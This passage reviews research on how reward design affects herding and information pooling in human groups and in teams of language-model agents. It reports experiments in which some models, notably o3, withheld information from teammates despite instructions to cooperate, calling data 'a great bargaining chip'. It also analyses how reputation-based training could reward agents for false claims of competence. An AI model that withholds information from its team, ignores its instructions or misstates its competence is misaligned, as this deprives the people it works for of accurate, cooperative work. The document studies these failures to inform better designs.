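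March and Ziegelmeyer found a similar effect without changing the payment rule. In each of nine sessions, 15 people guessed which of two options a random draw had selected, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time, and each earned one euro for their own correct guess. Later participants could see the guesses of seven of them but not the other eight. When following earlier guesses would have paid better than following their own signal, people whose guesses stayed hidden followed the earlier guesses 76% of the time. Those whose guesses others could see did so 65% of the time at first and 47% by the last part of the session.

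The gap closed when earlier guesses provided strong evidence, and near the end of a sequence, when few people were left to benefit. This fits with participants giving up a little money to inform others. Individual rewards may therefore produce less herding among agents that already care about the group.

*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) tested estimates rather than choices between two answers. In the experiment, 141 people in 23 groups of four to eight tried to locate places on a map of London. Each person marked a position on their phone, saw the map again and then gave a final answer. In half the conditions, the second map showed a star at the group's average first answer. With individual rewards, a person entered a prize draw each time their own final answer fell in the right square of the map.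 With shared rewards, everyone in the group entered each time the group's average final answer fell in the right square.

The researchers reported the probability that each effect had the direction the data suggested, so 50% would mean no evidence either way.

| Effect of showing the group's average | Individual pay | Collective pay |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the diversity of final answers | 99.9% | 73% |
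| Change in the group's error | 99.6% | 69% |

Under individual pay, people moved towards the star and the group's error rose, but neither effect was clear under collective pay. This is weaker support than the title suggests, because a clear effect under one payment rule and an unclear one under the other do not establish that the two effects differ. When Bazazi and colleagues compared the payment rules overall, the probability of a difference was only 76% for diversity and 65% for error.

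Copying alone also doesn't explain the larger error. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average stays the same. Some people must have moved more than others, or people who saw the star must have failed to make improvements they would otherwise have made when reconsidering.

Other research on individual pay is mixed. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, cites a study by Andersson and colleagues in which individual incentives reduced the effect of conformity on predictions of stock prices. This result need not contradict Bazazi and colleagues. People paid for their own accuracy may be less willing to repeat an answer they think is wrong, but still more willing to copy than people paid for the group's accuracy. Hung and Plott's experiment tests the hypothesis better because participants could infer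 each other's signals and the researchers changed the reward without changing the task.

### Paying more for unpopular answers

A designer could also keep individual rewards but pay less for a right answer that others have already given. Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, worked out how large the reduction should be. If each agent alone is right with probability $q$, the reward for a right answer that $a$ earlier agents have already given is

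$$Q^{-a}, \qquad \text{where } Q = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.7$, the first agent to give the right answer earns 1, the next 0.43 and the one after that 0.18. Suppose two agents have answered A and the third has a B signal. A still has a 70% chance of being right, but answering A earns 0.7 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13 on average, while answering B earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the third agent answers B. With an A signal it would answer A, so its answer reveals its signal, and the same holds for every later agent. The majority answer among nine agents is then right 90% of the time, though each agent's accuracy drops to 70%. The total reward for right answers can't exceed 1.75, however many agents there are.

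To use the rule, the designer must know roughly how hard the question is. In Mann's calculations, a small reduction usually helped even when it wasn't the ideal size, but too large a reduction made the majority less accurate than the ordinary separate reward did. The safe range was narrowest when agents were barely better than chance. A reward that increased with the number of earlier agents giving the same answer always made the majority less accurate.

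The method also assumes that the agents' signals are independent and not systematically wrong. Copies of one model may share an error, and encouraging each to answer from its own signal won't correct it. Mann notes that hiding earlier answers would also prevent cascades but requires tight control over what people see. A designer of AI agents often has that control and can collect every agent's answer before sharing any answers with the group.

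Mann's rule can also give agents a reason to withhold evidence. An agent waiting for its turn would lose by sending its evidence to an agent that answers earlier, because if that agent then gave the right answer, the reward for repeating it would fall.

### When everyone reads the same document

Hiding answers doesn't prevent agents from all relying on the same source. Suppose a yes-or-no question depends on four documents, each equally likely to support yes or no. Document 1 has weight 3, the others have weight 2 each, and the side with more total weight is right. Each of many agents can read only one document and gives the answer that document supports.

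An agent that reads document 1 is right 87.5% of the time, because that document supports the wrong answer only when the other three all support the right one. An agent that reads any other document is right 62.5% of the time. If each agent is rewarded for its own accuracy, every agent does best by reading document 1, so the majority is also right 87.5% of the time. If the agents split among the four documents in the ratio 3:2:2:2, the majority would always be right.

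Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modelled this problem with up to 10,000 sources of information. The agents gradually copied whichever agents earned more. Mann and Helbing compared three rewards:

- A separate accuracy reward drew almost every agent to the single most important source.
- A market reward, which divides a fixed prize among everyone who is right, spread the agents over the most important 10% of sources. With 10,000 sources, the majority was right about 65% of the time. An even spread over all the sources would have reached about 80%.
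- A minority reward, which pays for a right answer only when fewer than half of the agents are right, spread them over all the sources in proportion to their importance. The majority was right almost 100% of the time.

The minority reward goes to agents that are right when the majority is wrong. While everyone reads document 1, the majority is wrong 12.5% of the time. An agent that switches to document 2 is right every time this happens and collects the reward, so others start to copy it. They stop switching when the majority no longer makes mistakes.

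But the expected reward from every source falls to zero at the best distribution, as Mann and Helbing show in their supplement. The agents then have no reason to move elsewhere, but they would also have no reason to stay if reading a document took any effort. In the simulations, Mann and Helbing rescaled the rewards to keep the average payment constant. A designer who did the same would have to make larger and larger payments as the majority's mistakes became rarer, which would make the reward very noisy for training.

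The result also depends on agents answering honestly. If everyone else reads document 1, an agent could read it too and give the opposite answer. It would be right and in the minority 12.5% of the time, so it would earn as much as an honest reader of document 2 without adding new information. Mann and Helbing rule this out by assuming that every agent votes for what it observes.

Their agents also can't tell each other what they have read. If they could, the minority reward would discourage them from sharing a document exactly when sharing it would correct the group. Suppose four of nine agents are right and each earns the reward. If one of them shows its document to a fifth agent and persuades it, the majority becomes right and all five earn nothing.

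Two further assumptions are hard to meet in a small team of AI agents. The near-perfect accuracy requires many more agents than sources, whereas a team may have five agents and hundreds of documents. The importance of each source must also stay fixed while agents learn where to look by copying others. If a different document matters for each question, they can't learn a lasting division of labour, and assigning each agent a document would be simpler.

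The model shows that rewarding agents separately for accuracy can make them neglect useful evidence even when they never see each other's answers. It gives less support for using minority rewards among agents that can talk.

### Why agreement rewards are different

A team reward and an agreement reward both depend on what other agents do, but only the agreement reward is given for conformity itself. Suppose two agents have committed to A and a third has a document proving that the answer is B. The group adopts the majority's answer.

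| Reward to the third agent | If it answers A | If it answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy reward | 0 | 1 |
| Team reward | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement reward | 1 | 0 |

The agreement reward rewards the third agent for giving an answer it knows is wrong. Under the team reward, the agent gets nothing either way because it is too late to change the result. If the third agent could instead show its document before the others committed, the team reward would give it a clear reason to do so. Under the agreement reward, it would receive 1 whether the document persuaded everyone to answer B or it kept quiet and also answered A. Because the agreement reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, it also allows collusion.

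The zeros in the middle row point to a weakness of team rewards. If nine agents answer from independent signals that are right 70% of the time, one agent's vote decides the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 14% of the time. Otherwise, a team reward based on the majority is the same whatever the agent answers. The agent therefore has no reason to conform and little reason to resist a habit of conforming.

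People can have a habit of following others without being rewarded for it. In an experiment in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, participants chose between gambles in groups of three. After a loss, they were more likely to stay with the losing option if the other two had also chosen it than if both had chosen the alternative.

### Herding to protect a reputation

An agent may also copy others to impress whoever evaluates it. In 1990, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that a manager may imitate an earlier manager's decision to seem more able. This can happen because able managers tend to receive similar evidence, so agreement looks like a sign of ability.

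For example, suppose each of two agents has a 50% chance of being able. Able agents receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while the others guess at random. An evaluator assumes that both agents answered from their own signals and revises its estimate of agent 2's ability after learning the right answer.

| Agent 2's answer | Probability that agent 2 is able, if it was right | Probability that agent 2 is able, if it was wrong |
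|---|---|---|
| Same as agent 1's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from agent 1's | 53% | 13% |

Agent 2 gets a better reputation by giving the same answer as agent 1, whether that answer turns out to be right or wrong. The benefit is greatest when the answer is wrong, because a shared mistake could have come from the signal that able agents share. If agent 2's reward depends on its reputation, it has a reason to copy agent 1 even when its own evidence is stronger.

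The evaluator here rewards agreement without intending to. A similar incentive to agree could arise among AI agents if a coordinating system used their past answers to decide which agents to trust with later work. Scoring each answer only against the truth removes this incentive, but an agent that sees earlier answers can still join a cascade.

Relative rewards can create a similar pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Zwiebel showing that managers judged against their peers may stick to inferior industry standards. The contests that Lichtendahl and colleagues analysed pushed forecasts apart because only the closest one won, but an agent that mainly needs to avoid falling behind is safer doing what the others do.

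## Do people share less when they are paid individually?

People leave out information that only they have, even when they gain nothing by doing so. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A's full profile had eight positive points and four negative ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In the others, each student read all of A's negative points but only two of the positive ones, and no two students had the same pair. The students received course credit whatever they chose, and the researchers warned them that other members might have different information.

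When members had full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the profiles were split. Discussion often made things worse. In the groups where the split made B look best, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. All seven split-profile groups that chose A happened to start with at least two members who already preferred it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information when their members began by disagreeing about B and C, but those groups chose A no more often.

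Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four know comes up

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

of the time. In the groups whose information favoured B, all four students knew A's negative points and B's positive ones, while the points in A's favour and against B each had a single holder. On average, the discussion would bring up 2.4 points for A and 3.0 against, compared with 3.0 for B and 1.2 against. B would sound better although the full profiles favour A. Stasser and Titus add a second bias, which is that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

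*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), which combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people, later found the same pattern. It measured the tendency to discuss shared facts more than unshared ones as a correlation, where zero would mean equal time for both. The correlation was 0.69 across 23 sets of results from hidden-profile tasks. It was lower when the task had a demonstrably right answer (0.62) than when it was a matter of judgement (0.86), though the second figure is based on only four sets of results.

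Unshared facts also matter most. The correlation between discussing them and team performance was 0.50. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed shared facts more, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

These results make it harder to blame individual rewards when people withhold information. The students in the presidential experiment, like agents that are each rewarded separately for accuracy, had nothing to gain or lose by sharing, and they shared too little out of habit.

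### Cooperation and competition

Groups whose members cooperate share more. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.57 between cooperation and information sharing, but most of the studies measured cooperation by asking members how cooperative their team had been, and members may rate their team highly because they have just heard plenty of useful information. The correlation was 0.44 when sharing was measured by the discussion of unshared facts, but this was based on only four results, which varied widely.

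Experiments that create cooperation or competition avoid this problem. Toma and Butera (2009) ran two such experiments, in which groups of three worked on a hidden profile. In the first, people who were competing withheld more unshared information than people who were cooperating, but the difference for shared information was not statistically significant. The theory of contests predicts this, since repeating a fact that a rival already knows gives the rival no new information.

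Competition also made people more reluctant to give up their initial preferences, and the groups made worse decisions. Toma and Butera traced the worse decisions to how little members used information that contradicted those preferences. Forcing competing agents to reveal every document might therefore not be enough, because the agents could still refuse to change their answers.

Some people also lie when their interests conflict with the group's. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) devised an information pooling game that combines this conflict with the split information of a hidden profile. In three experiments, prosocial people honestly revealed information that was both private and important, while selfish people concealed or falsified it. Both took account of how important a fact was and who else knew it, so the selfish players weren't simply being careless.

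However, prosocial people aren't honest with everyone. In four earlier experiments, reported in *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004), participants gave information to another person whose decision would affect them both. They gave less accurate information and more false information to a competitive person than to a cooperative one, and this difference was larger among prosocial participants than among selfish ones. A person who normally shares may stop when they expect the other side to exploit what they say.

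These experiments support the hypothesis for relative rewards. They are much weaker evidence about separate accuracy rewards, which involve no competition. The difference between selfish and prosocial people also doesn't show that a group bonus would make a selfish person share. The bonus might work if selfish people withhold information for personal gain, but it would also have to overcome the common habit of discussing what everyone already knows.

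### When an observer judges each member

Many people's pay depends on what someone else thinks of their ability. Fehrler and Hughes (2016) studied this with 132 students in Zurich in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. In each round, two voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with each colour equally likely. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, in which case they saw a ball that matched the jar's colour. Otherwise, the ball they saw matched only 55% of the time.

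The voters sent each other a message about the colour they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The pair's decision was red only if both voted red. A third student, the observer, then learnt the true colour and estimated the probability that a voter was well informed. The voter's pay was proportional to that estimate, so a right decision raised a voter's pay only if it made the voter look well informed.

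The researchers varied what the observer could see. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the pair's decision and had to give both voters the same rating, so the voters had a common interest, as they would under a team reward. Under full transparency, the observer also saw the messages, the chat and each vote. In a third version, the observer saw the votes but not the conversation.

| What the observer saw | Poorly informed voters who lied about their colour or hid it | Well-informed voters who did so | Wrong decisions, blue jar | Wrong decisions, red jar | Wrong decisions, all |
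|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's decision only | 2.5% | 0% | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Everything | 18.8% | 2.1% | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| Individual votes | 6.8% | 24.0% | 16% | 46% | 31% |

Under secrecy, 92% of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost none of them lied. Under full transparency, only half said anything about it, and 51% of the claims to be well informed were false. This made the true claims less useful. When a partner claimed to be well informed and reported the opposite colour, every poorly informed voter followed the partner under secrecy, but only 47% did so under full transparency. Switching would have suggested to the observer that the voter had been unsure all along.

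In the third version, well-informed voters lied about the colour 19% of the time and stayed silent another 5%. This surprised Fehrler and Hughes, because voters share everything in the most informative equilibrium of their model, since the observer can't see the conversation. But the voters had a reason to prefer an uninformed partner, because helping a partner makes one's own right answer less impressive. If both voters share everything, a voter who gets the answer right has a 33.5% chance of being well informed. If each relies on their own ball, the chance is 37.7%, because fewer poorly informed voters get the answer right.

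Judging each voter separately created some of the incentives of a contest, even though nobody had set one up. Still, a single lie neither raised nor lowered the liar's pay, because observers rated each voter on their own vote and gave little weight to the pair's decision.

The harm from transparency also depended on the voting rule. Two voters who each stick to their own colour rarely agree on red, so transparency nearly doubled the errors when the jar was red and reduced them when it was blue. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid changing course by mistake could reasonably prefer transparency.

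Other evidence suggests that people share more than they have an incentive to. Fehrler and Hughes cite an experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which open discussion led committee members to share everything, despite a clear reason to keep their information private. In the Zurich experiment, participants chatting under full transparency were also more honest than the model predicted, though still much less honest than under secrecy.

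### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The committee that sets US interest rates went through a similar change in 1993. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks, though not all the presidents vote at once. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the tapes were later erased. That October, most members learned that transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and members could expect everything they said from then on to be published too.

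Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, followed the 19 members serving at the time, from four years before the change to four years after it. In the part of the meeting where members debated what to do, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, as prepared speeches partly replaced conversation.

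Other things changed in those years, including the state of the economy, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to establish, with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve. Relative to the veterans, the newer members' questions in the policy debate fell by a further 52% of the earlier average. They also discussed fewer topics and became slightly more likely to agree with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The evidence for that last effect is fragile, because it appeared when dissent was estimated statistically from the topics members discussed but was not significant when dissent was measured from a direct record of what members voiced.

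The change also had a benefit. Earlier in each meeting, members gave prepared presentations on the economy. In these, the newer members cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before, again relative to the veterans. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the topics they had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. But influence is an imperfect measure of useful information, and they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

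The formal votes changed more. Governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four times after 1993 (Calomiris, 2020). The regional presidents dissented 72 times from 1994 onwards. Calomiris attributes the decline to members settling embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Some governors may therefore have voted with the majority while still disagreeing, and colleagues may have persuaded others. The transcripts are only one possible cause of the decline. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning, whereas the presidents worked in other cities.

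### What could apply to AI agents

The arithmetic of unshared facts applies to any group, human or AI, in which each member mentions only some of what it knows, so a strict limit on message length could cause the same problem among AI agents. An agent that can send its whole document avoids the problem, provided the others read it. Among people, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found more sharing in structured discussions, such as those where organisers told members to go through all their information before deciding. A designer can enforce such a rule on AI agents more easily than a manager can on a committee, for example by collecting each agent's evidence before asking for its answer.

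The effect of competition should also apply to agents trained on a relative reward, even if they feel no rivalry. It is less certain to apply to agents that only read about a competition in their prompt.

Reputation is harder to apply to AI agents. Committee members care about their future jobs and their standing with colleagues, and an AI agent that stops running after one task has neither. But agents would face a similar pressure if their training reward depended on how capable a judge thought they were. In the Zurich experiment, observers who could see everything rated voters who claimed to be well informed about 15 percentage points higher, after controlling for the voters' first message and vote. Training on such ratings would reward agents simply for claiming to be well informed.

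Trained agents might then make false claims about their ability more often than the students did. Many poorly informed voters said nothing about it or admitted the truth, although a false claim would have earned them a better rating. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that some people dislike lying, or wanted the pair to get the right answer. Students who abandoned their own colour when their partner claimed to be well informed also lost only 0.65 Swiss francs on average. Reinforcement learning would tend to remove the students' restraint about lying unless the reward discouraged false claims.

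Other findings depend on how people feel about each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues to a crime in *Group composition and decision making*. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers combined their opinions. If people share more freely among acquaintances because disagreeing feels safer, the result has no obvious counterpart among agents that don't remember one another.

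Sharing also depends on how a group communicates. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that virtual communication improved the sharing of unique information but made teams less open in general. This is mildly encouraging for agents that communicate only in text, although the findings come from people, whose motives may differ from those of agents.

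Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts seems to have made newer members prepare harder, but this benefit may be the least likely to carry over to AI agents. Members have a reason to prepare less, because studying the economy takes time they could spend on something else. An AI agent has no such reason to skimp on reading its documents unless its reward penalizes the computation it uses. Without that penalty, judging agents individually could make them more guarded in conversation without making them better prepared.

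## Do language-model agents withhold information?

Some language-model agents fail to pass on information even when they lose nothing by sharing it and have been told to cooperate. Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with a game that gives agents almost no reason to withhold information.

Ten agents, all running the same model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with its own set. An agent always has two tasks open. Each task needs four pieces picked at random from the 100, so an agent can finish almost nothing alone. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can send as many requests and pieces as they like, and they keep a copy of every piece they send.

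An agent earns $10,000 in the game's money for submitting a task but nothing for sending a piece to another agent. However, the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

The best policy is simple: ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so the group can finish about

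$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ tasks} \times \frac{20 \text{ rounds}}{2} = 200$$

tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because agents gradually collect copies of each other's pieces. Yadav and colleagues used 204 as the ceiling.

The experiment covered eight models, with five runs of the game for each. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the ceiling and o3-mini reached 50%, but o3, a more capable model from the same company as o3-mini, reached only 17%. A model's ranking on a general chatbot leaderboard hardly predicted its score, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

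### Unwilling or unable?

A low score could mean that agents didn't send what others asked for, didn't ask for what they needed, or forgot to submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence.

In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf and the agents decided whether to reply, so a low score means the model has trouble sharing. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents decided what to request and when to submit, so a low score means trouble with the work itself. The table shows the results as a percentage of the ceiling.

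| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information well but was bad at asking for it, and o3 had the opposite problem. When the system sent the pieces on its behalf, o3 finished nearly everything, so it clearly understood the task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they did not cooperate.

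The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker than the table suggests. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system automated requests, and reluctance to share doesn't explain why having less to do would lower the score. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. With automated requests, it still answered 77%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. GPT-5-mini's score also halved, even though it answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%). The system repeated its requests every round, and the extra messages may have distracted the agents from their own work. A low score in the automated-requests column can therefore partly reflect incompetence.

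### Haggling over free information

The agents' notes give a second way to tell the two failures apart. The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy every round in a note the others couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

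o3 wrote about information as something to trade, although the rules did not involve buying or selling it. In one note, it described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini proposed swaps, while Gemini-2.5-Pro planned to answer other agents' requests first.

A model's notes don't reliably show why it acted, and a phrase search can miss reasons the agent didn't write down. Agents also reread their earlier notes each round, so an agent that once wrote about leverage kept seeing the idea. Still, the notes fit o3's behaviour well and make deliberate withholding an unlikely explanation for o3-mini's.

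Even a short delay can greatly reduce the number of tasks finished in this game, without any agent refusing a request outright. If two agents each wait for the other to send first, and this makes a task take four rounds instead of two, the group can finish only 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 tasks, half the ceiling.

Haggling can benefit an agent in a repeated exchange if the others would otherwise refuse to share. But these ten agents were copies of one model with the same instruction to cooperate. An agent would have gained nothing by holding a piece back if all of them had sent pieces on request, but when all of them wait for a trade, the others' stalling gives each agent some reason to keep waiting.

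This setup combines separate rewards with an instruction to act as a team. Each agent's payoff is the same whether or not it shares, so its behavior depends on its habits and instructions. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly shared, while o3 bargained despite the instruction.

### What made the agents share more

If indifference is the problem, a very small payment for sharing should solve it. Yadav and colleagues offered the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the revenue from a task. In a second test, they spelled out the best policy in three steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once). In a third, they hid public notices, the agents' own earlier notes, and the board showing every agent's earnings. The table shows how much the number of completed tasks changed.

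| Model | Sharing bonus | Explicit steps | Earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +191% | +83% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +74% | +99% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +47% | +78% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +20% | +25% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20% | +64% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5% | +6% | −15% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. This is the experiment's strongest sign that a payoff stated in a prompt can change how much agents share. But 100 tasks is only half the maximum, so indifference can't fully explain o3's low output. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell 5%, well within the variation between runs, so the bonus probably had no effect on a model that already shared.

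GPT-5-mini gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. Yadav and colleagues consider this model unwilling, and they describe the bonus as the remedy for unwilling models and the steps as the remedy for incompetent ones. But one of the three steps is to send what other agents request, so that step addresses unwillingness too. Under the general instruction to maximise group revenue, agents had to work out for themselves that this meant answering every request immediately.

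Researchers hid the earnings to test whether a scoreboard had made the agents competitive. Smaller models improved, which fits that explanation, but o3's gain was within the variation between runs. The agents also lost their old notes at the same time, so the improvement could also have come from forgetting earlier plans to bargain.

None of these versions paid the agents as a team. The bonus rewarded sending a piece whether or not it helped anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether o3 would have shared more if its earnings had depended on the group's revenue. The models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the game with models released in 2026.

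### When the agents want the same result

Groups also fail to pool information when every agent benefits from a right answer. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks including the evacuation. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67%. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-nano.

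In one version of the evacuation task, the prompt offers each agent $1 for choosing the right place and another $1 if everyone else does too. The groups still failed, even though the agents were not competing and any agent that withheld a decisive fact risked losing both dollars.

Li and colleagues then varied the conditions for groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks.

| Condition | Accuracy after discussion |
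|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23% |
| Agents know that their information differs | 37% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 47% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before the discussion | 97% |

The agents nearly always chose correctly when they had the facts, so most of their errors came from failing to share them. A separate agent that summarised the discussion after every round didn't help, because it could only repeat what others had already mentioned. The instruction to share everything solved only part of the problem, perhaps because the prompt also limited each message to one or two sentences. Groups of people were right 38% of the time on the same three tasks, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

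A group can fail often even if its members withhold rarely. Suppose each of four agents mentions its private fact 75% of the time, and the group needs all four facts. The chance that all of them come out is

$$0.75^4 \approx 32\%.$$

A group score of 30% doesn't mean that agents hide 70% of what they know. Suppose a group succeeds only if every agent mentions its fact, and each agent independently does so 75% of the time. Four agents would then succeed about 32% of the time, three agents 42%, and seven agents 13%. For four agents to reach 80%, each would have to mention its fact about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline with group size, from 51% accuracy with three agents to 2% with seven, although they used different tasks for different group sizes.

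In the final version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that a simple conversation structure closed much of the gap by requiring each agent to bring up new facts and challenge the answer the group was leaning towards.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same failure in newer models, with Mythos 5 as a large exception. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property, and each model played 400 times. A majority of the group chose the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

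If four agents each chose at random between two options, at least three would vote for the right one 31% of the time, so most of the other models did about as well as chance or worse. Models can do this badly because agents that reason well from the shared facts alone will agree on the wrong option.

The result for Mythos 5 shows that groups can overcome much of the problem without a special reward or a forced exchange of facts, but it doesn't show how. Mythos 5 agents may volunteer more private facts, or they may give more weight to a fact that only one agent reports, and the final votes look the same in both cases. Anthropic suggests that groups fail both because agents never mention some facts and because they don't press others once a consensus has formed.

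### Failures that need no motive

An agent in a hidden profile may not realise that it has anything to share. In HiddenBench, an agent that knows about the dam could assume the others know about it too. Li and colleagues noticed that the better models realised during the conversation that the agents had different information, and remarked, for instance, that a point was new to them. Weaker models tended to agree on an answer before the private facts came up. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in much simpler coordination problems, where leading models struggled largely because they reasoned badly about what their partners believed.

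How a group organises its discussion can also keep facts hidden. *TeamGym* gives every agent the same team payoff and checks that one agent with all the key facts can solve each problem. Across eight models, splitting those facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents first had to find the facts in long documents.

In some of these teams, a coordinator chose who would speak and asked them a question. This worked badly when one agent held nearly all the key facts. That agent almost always got a turn, but the question covered only part of what it knew, and it answered only what was asked. For example, a coordinator that asks an analyst about a company's revenue may never hear about its debt. When the researchers replaced the question with a general invitation to contribute, the agent reported more, and teams no longer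 did worse when the facts were concentrated in one agent than when they were spread out.

Tight limits on message length had a similar effect. With GPT-5.5, raising the limit from 32 tokens to 128 (very roughly, 25 words to 100) increased success on two sets of legal tasks from 55% to 79%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

But sending more messages doesn't always help. In a set of tax cases, researchers gave background documents to participants who held none of the key facts. These participants filled the discussion with material from the documents, and the group's success rate fell from 70% to about 22%. Deleting their messages before the final decision brought it back to 69%. Rewarding agents for sending as much as possible would have made these teams perform worse.

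Agents can also share everything and still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model a maze to solve, with about half the squares hidden on each copy's map. The two had to agree on every move. Almost all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. In one conversation, both agents readily described their maps, but one gave positions as row then column and the other as column then row. The first agent then accepted that a square was a wall, even though its own map showed the square was open.

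Other agents may also ignore a fact after hearing it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. It cites an experiment in which a language model leading discussions among people got them to share more information but did not improve their decisions. GPT-4.1's 97% under forced disclosure suggests that using the facts was a smaller problem than disclosing them in HiddenBench, where the private facts are short and decisive. Using them may be a larger problem in longer or more technical tasks. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that agents making joint decisions exchanged too little information, but also reasoned poorly and made mathematical mistakes.

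These failures matter for the choice of reward because a better payoff may not fix them. An agent working for the team's success still won't send a fact it assumes everyone has. Stating a payoff in the prompt can't correct that assumption, but a reward in training might teach the agent to mention such facts anyway. Chen and colleagues got agents to disclose more evidence early in a discussion by training them.

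### Experiments that vary the payoff

The best test of the hypothesis would be to give the same agents the same task under separate, relative and team rewards, and measure how much evidence they share. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this with language models, though a few come close.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, studied agents with individual payoffs that give them a real reason to keep quiet. Three agents with private signals traded on the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, an agent that moves the market's estimated probability from $p$ to $q$ earns

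$$\ln \frac{q}{p}.$$

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5. The agent that moves it to 0.9 earns 0.59, and all later trades together can add at most 0.11. The agents are therefore competing for a limited total, and one that announces its signal before trading may lose the profit to another agent.

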